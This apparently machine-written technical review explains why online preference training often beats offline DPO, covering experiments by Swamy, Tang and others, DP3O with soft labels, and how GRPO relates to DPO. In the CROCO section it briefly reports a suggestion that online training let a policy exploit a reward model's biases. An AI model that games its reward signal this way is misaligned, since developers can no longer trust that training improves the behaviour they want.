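When both runs started from the SFT model and took the same number of steps, training on new pairs beat training on human pairs by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. For the smaller model, a second epoch on the human pairs added 2.5 points, while the same number of steps on new pairs added 9.6. For the larger model, running DPO on the human pairs before the new ones gave no extra benefit.

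The policy generated each set of responses only once, so these runs are single rounds of iterative DPO rather than strictly online training.

GPT-4o's judgments might have favoured some quirk of the online models. To check this, Swamy and colleagues also calculated a score that needs no judge and combines the fit to the human labels with the KL divergence from the reference policy. A round of training on new pairs improved that score as well.

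The new pairs differ from the human ones in the reward gap between the two responses, as well as in who wrote them. If reward scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 25 responses are about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. The experiment shows that the new pairs are better training data, but not which of their properties makes them better.

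### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap and find five of them insufficient.

One explanation is that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves. The objection is that the reward model's labels add no information and that, given the reward model, we could even calculate the optimal policy without sampling. But this argument about information doesn't account for computation. Nobody can carry out that calculation over every possible response, so sampling may still be the practical way to approach the optimum.

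Offline DPO's weak control over the KL divergence could also be responsible. Swamy and colleagues accept that it contributes, but note that adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and that SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Their experiment also supports the view that KL control isn't the full explanation. The online runs performed better even though their new responses came from a single draw, and so couldn't reveal later drift any better than the offline data could. Coverage may still explain part of the gap, because the human pairs came from many different policies and represent the starting model's own responses less well than the new ones do.

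Extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find even if they are redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. If so, more samples should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of new pairs by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The additional pairs were therefore of little use, but the original set of new pairs could still have made a good policy easier to find.

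Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the team used less varied data, having the SFT model generate all the pairs and GPT-4o label them. DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, and a further round on new pairs from the resulting model reached 65.2%, so a further round helped even with less varied data. But training the SFT model on newly labelled pairs of its own reached only 58.8%. This method's lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 once the offline pairs also came from the SFT model. Much of the original gap may therefore be due to the source of the responses, although GPT-4o was both labeller and judge in this test, which probably favoured offline DPO.

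The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a response: a separate reward model, a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's log-ratios. The separate model was the most accurate on held-out human pairs, and DPO's log-ratios were the least accurate. The order was the same when each method picked the best of many new summaries. These results support the explanation, but they don't show why the separate model should be better even on pairs like those it was trained on.

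### A reward that is simpler than its policy

Swamy and colleagues favour the hypothesis behind their third theorem, that a simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than the policy it implies.

If the reward for summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. Models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as models of the same size, and larger ones were not clearly better.

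The hypothesis also predicts that online training won't help if the reward is as complicated as the policy. The team tested this on two tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round on new pairs raised this only to 23.2%. The second task used ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a hidden human summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect reward model would have to encode every hidden summary, and a policy that encoded them could output them directly. DPO scored 0.354, a further round on new pairs gave 0.352, and a second epoch on the original pairs gave 0.358.

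Both predictions held, but other explanations predict the same results. Two-word summaries give a policy little room to drift, and a dataset can cover them easily. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model isn't given the hidden summaries, so its labels are probably poor. No explanation that relies on accurate labels would predict a gain there.

A large gap on a task where the reward is clearly as complicated as the policy could count against the hypothesis. So could a gap that persists with unlimited comparisons, since enough data would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues also expect a wider gap on tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn dialogue, so a narrower gap there would be evidence against the hypothesis.

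The effect of dataset size is hard to test in practice. In another version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They consider this compatible with their hypothesis because even the full dataset may be far too small to determine the policy. A shrinking gap would also have been compatible with the hypothesis, so the test could hardly have refuted it.

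### How recent the responses need to be

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) conclude that the responses should come from the current policy. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, mostly with policies of 770 million parameters. Their four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

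The team used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human labellers. They trained a smaller preference model on its labels for the offline pairs, and this smaller model evaluated the new responses during online training. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training. Its best result was also higher on every dataset, even though the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

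In their most informative test, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling keeps the same responses and labels, but most pairs no longer come from a policy close to the one being trained. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled pairs were little better than the original offline ones. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, results were close to those of online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses can come from a slightly older policy.

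Simple rewards alone don't easily explain this result. A separate preference model labelled the shuffled pairs, as in the online run, but the policy learned much less from them. Accurate labels therefore don't seem to be enough if the responses are too far from what the policy currently writes.

High-quality responses weren't enough either. Training the SFT model on pairs written by the final online policy improved it only slightly, even though that policy had a very high win rate. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. A team that can't sample during training can still benefit by having the SFT model write the pairs.

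Tang and colleagues also found that ranking responses and writing them are different skills. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. Online policies did no better than chance on those pairs but wrote better responses.

The order of the data mattered less when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on only the better response in each pair: shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This fits the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe, because fine-tuning on the better response, unlike IPO, doesn't train the policy to make any particular response less likely.

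Increasing policy size to as much as 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly and did not close it. The experiments used older models and public datasets, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

### Passing the reward model's judgement to an offline loss

Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute much of the gap to the separate preference model. They trained Pythia models on single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a separate preference model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The separate model's predicted preference probabilities were closer to the true ones than the DPO policy's, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

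They then randomly flipped the training labels. The policy could memorise the flipped labels, but the separate model could not. This fits the idea that a separate model tends to learn simpler rewards, which would make it less likely to memorise label errors.

Their method, DP3O, gives the policy access to the separate model's judgement without generating any new responses. It first trains the preference model on the human pairs and uses it to estimate p̂, the probability that people prefer the chosen response in each pair. It then trains the policy with the DPO loss, but replaces the label's probability of 1 with

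target = α + (1 − α) p̂

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If p̂ is 70% and α is 0.5, the target is 85%. With β = 0.05, the loss for that pair is lowest at a log-ratio gap of about 35 nats, whereas under ordinary DPO a single label has no finite best gap.

The next table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each win rate is the average of the win rates against the SFT model's responses and against the dataset's chosen responses. Reward distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues, fits the policy's implicit rewards to a reward model's scores.

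| | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang, Zhou and Cai call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but even with correct labels, DP3O closes only half of the 9.4-point gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The other half may come from the new responses, which DP3O doesn't use. Their explanation would then be compatible with that of Tang and colleagues, because a separate model would supply better labels and recent responses would let the policy make better use of them.

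The source of the soft labels also matters. Results were worse when a DPO policy, rather than the separate model, supplied the probabilities, so softening the labels doesn't account for the whole gain. The improvement was smaller on larger models, where DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B.

### When new samples do not help

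With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO did far worse than any offline method, and the true reward of its responses fell below the SFT model's. The preference model had learned from almost random labels, but iterative DPO treats the choice of best and worst response as certain and trains on more of these choices each round. Whether new responses help therefore depends on having a reasonably accurate reward model.

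Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, report a case where sampling during training brought no benefit even with a strong public reward model. In their main experiments, which were offline, a model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then tried online DPO with EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks, using the same reward model but only 16 responses per prompt. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

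Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that online training created a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. The experiment can't confirm this, because the online runs also had fewer responses to choose from. It covered one language and one online method, and they themselves call the result suggestive.

The Danish comparison in *CROCO* also doesn't contradict the experiment by Swamy and colleagues. In both papers, a model wrote responses once, a separate reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained on a fixed set of pairs. *CROCO* calls this setup offline, while Swamy and colleagues call it online. The Danish comparison tests whether to keep sampling after that.

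The policy's own responses still seemed to help in *CROCO*. When trained on all languages together, EuroLLM-9B did worse in five of seven languages with pairs written by the smaller model aya-3B than with its own pairs. The smaller model's responses may also have been lower quality, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote them.

### How far GRPO and DPO are equivalent

GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards, so it resembles DPO on new samples. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is a form of contrastive learning closely related to DPO. The connection is clearest when correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0.

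Suppose a group of K responses contains m correct and n wrong ones. The average reward is m/K and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K. Each correct response then has an advantage of √(n/m), and each wrong one has −√(m/n). Without clipping or a KL penalty, averaging each advantage times ∇ log π over the group gives the update

( √(mn) / K ) × [ average ∇ log π of correct responses − average ∇ log π of wrong responses ]

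*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives this result and points out that it is a weighted average over pairs of one correct and one wrong response. Each pair contributes ∇ log π(correct) − ∇ log π(wrong), the same difference that appears in DPO's gradient. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar pairwise form that includes clipping.

With one correct and one wrong response, the advantages are 1 and −1. Wu and colleagues therefore propose GRPO with only two responses per prompt. They argue that a larger group mainly reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

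For a single prompt, this is true of the direction of the average update but not of its size. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the factor in front of the bracket averages p(1 − p) for groups of two and approaches √(p(1 − p)) for very large groups. With groups of two, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time has a factor 36% as large as one that it solves half the time. With very large groups, the factor is 60% as large. Smaller groups therefore put relatively less weight on hard prompts.

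GRPO and DPO also weight the pairs differently. DPO's weight depends on the reference policy and shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected response's. GRPO's weight depends only on how many responses in the group are correct, so any pull towards the reference policy must come from a separate KL term. The two methods can therefore push a pair in the same direction at one step but lead to different final policies.

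With graded rewards, the weight that GRPO gives a pair also depends on the other responses in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example of four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the first two differ by 2 when they are the only responses in the group, but by only about 0.9 when the group contains all four. In DPO, adding other responses to the data doesn't change the weight of an existing pair at a given policy. The equivalence therefore covers only the direction of the update with two-valued rewards, and the two objectives still differ.

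### Training pipelines and checkable rewards

Developers can also use direct and online training one after the other. According to Zhao and colleagues, recent systems increasingly combine supervised data, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 reasoning model, for example, was trained with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas InstructGPT had no direct preference stage. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models trained with online reinforcement learning rather than offline maximum likelihood.

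Zhao and colleagues' reason for combining the stages is that responses from other sources can teach a model behaviour it doesn't yet produce reliably, while training on its own responses corrects the mistakes it actually makes. This favours putting the offline stages first.

In GRPO, if every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no gradient. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in about 8% of groups. At a 10% success rate, this rises to 57%. An offline stage that raises the success rate from 1% to 10% therefore gives reinforcement learning about seven times as many useful groups. A shortage of correct answers may also be why online training did not beat DPO on Li's smallest model.

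Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need a preference model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests. Checking a new answer adds information that the training data didn't contain, so the puzzle about information doesn't arise. Tang and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning usually assumes access to the true reward, which gives online training a clear advantage.

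The KL penalty is also less necessary when there is no learned reward model to exploit, and practice varies. GRPO as first published includes a KL term but makes the latest policy the new reference at each stage of training, much as Kimi k1.5 does between rounds. Li's online runs had no KL penalty, while Shah and colleagues needed one to keep training stable when the responses were out of date.
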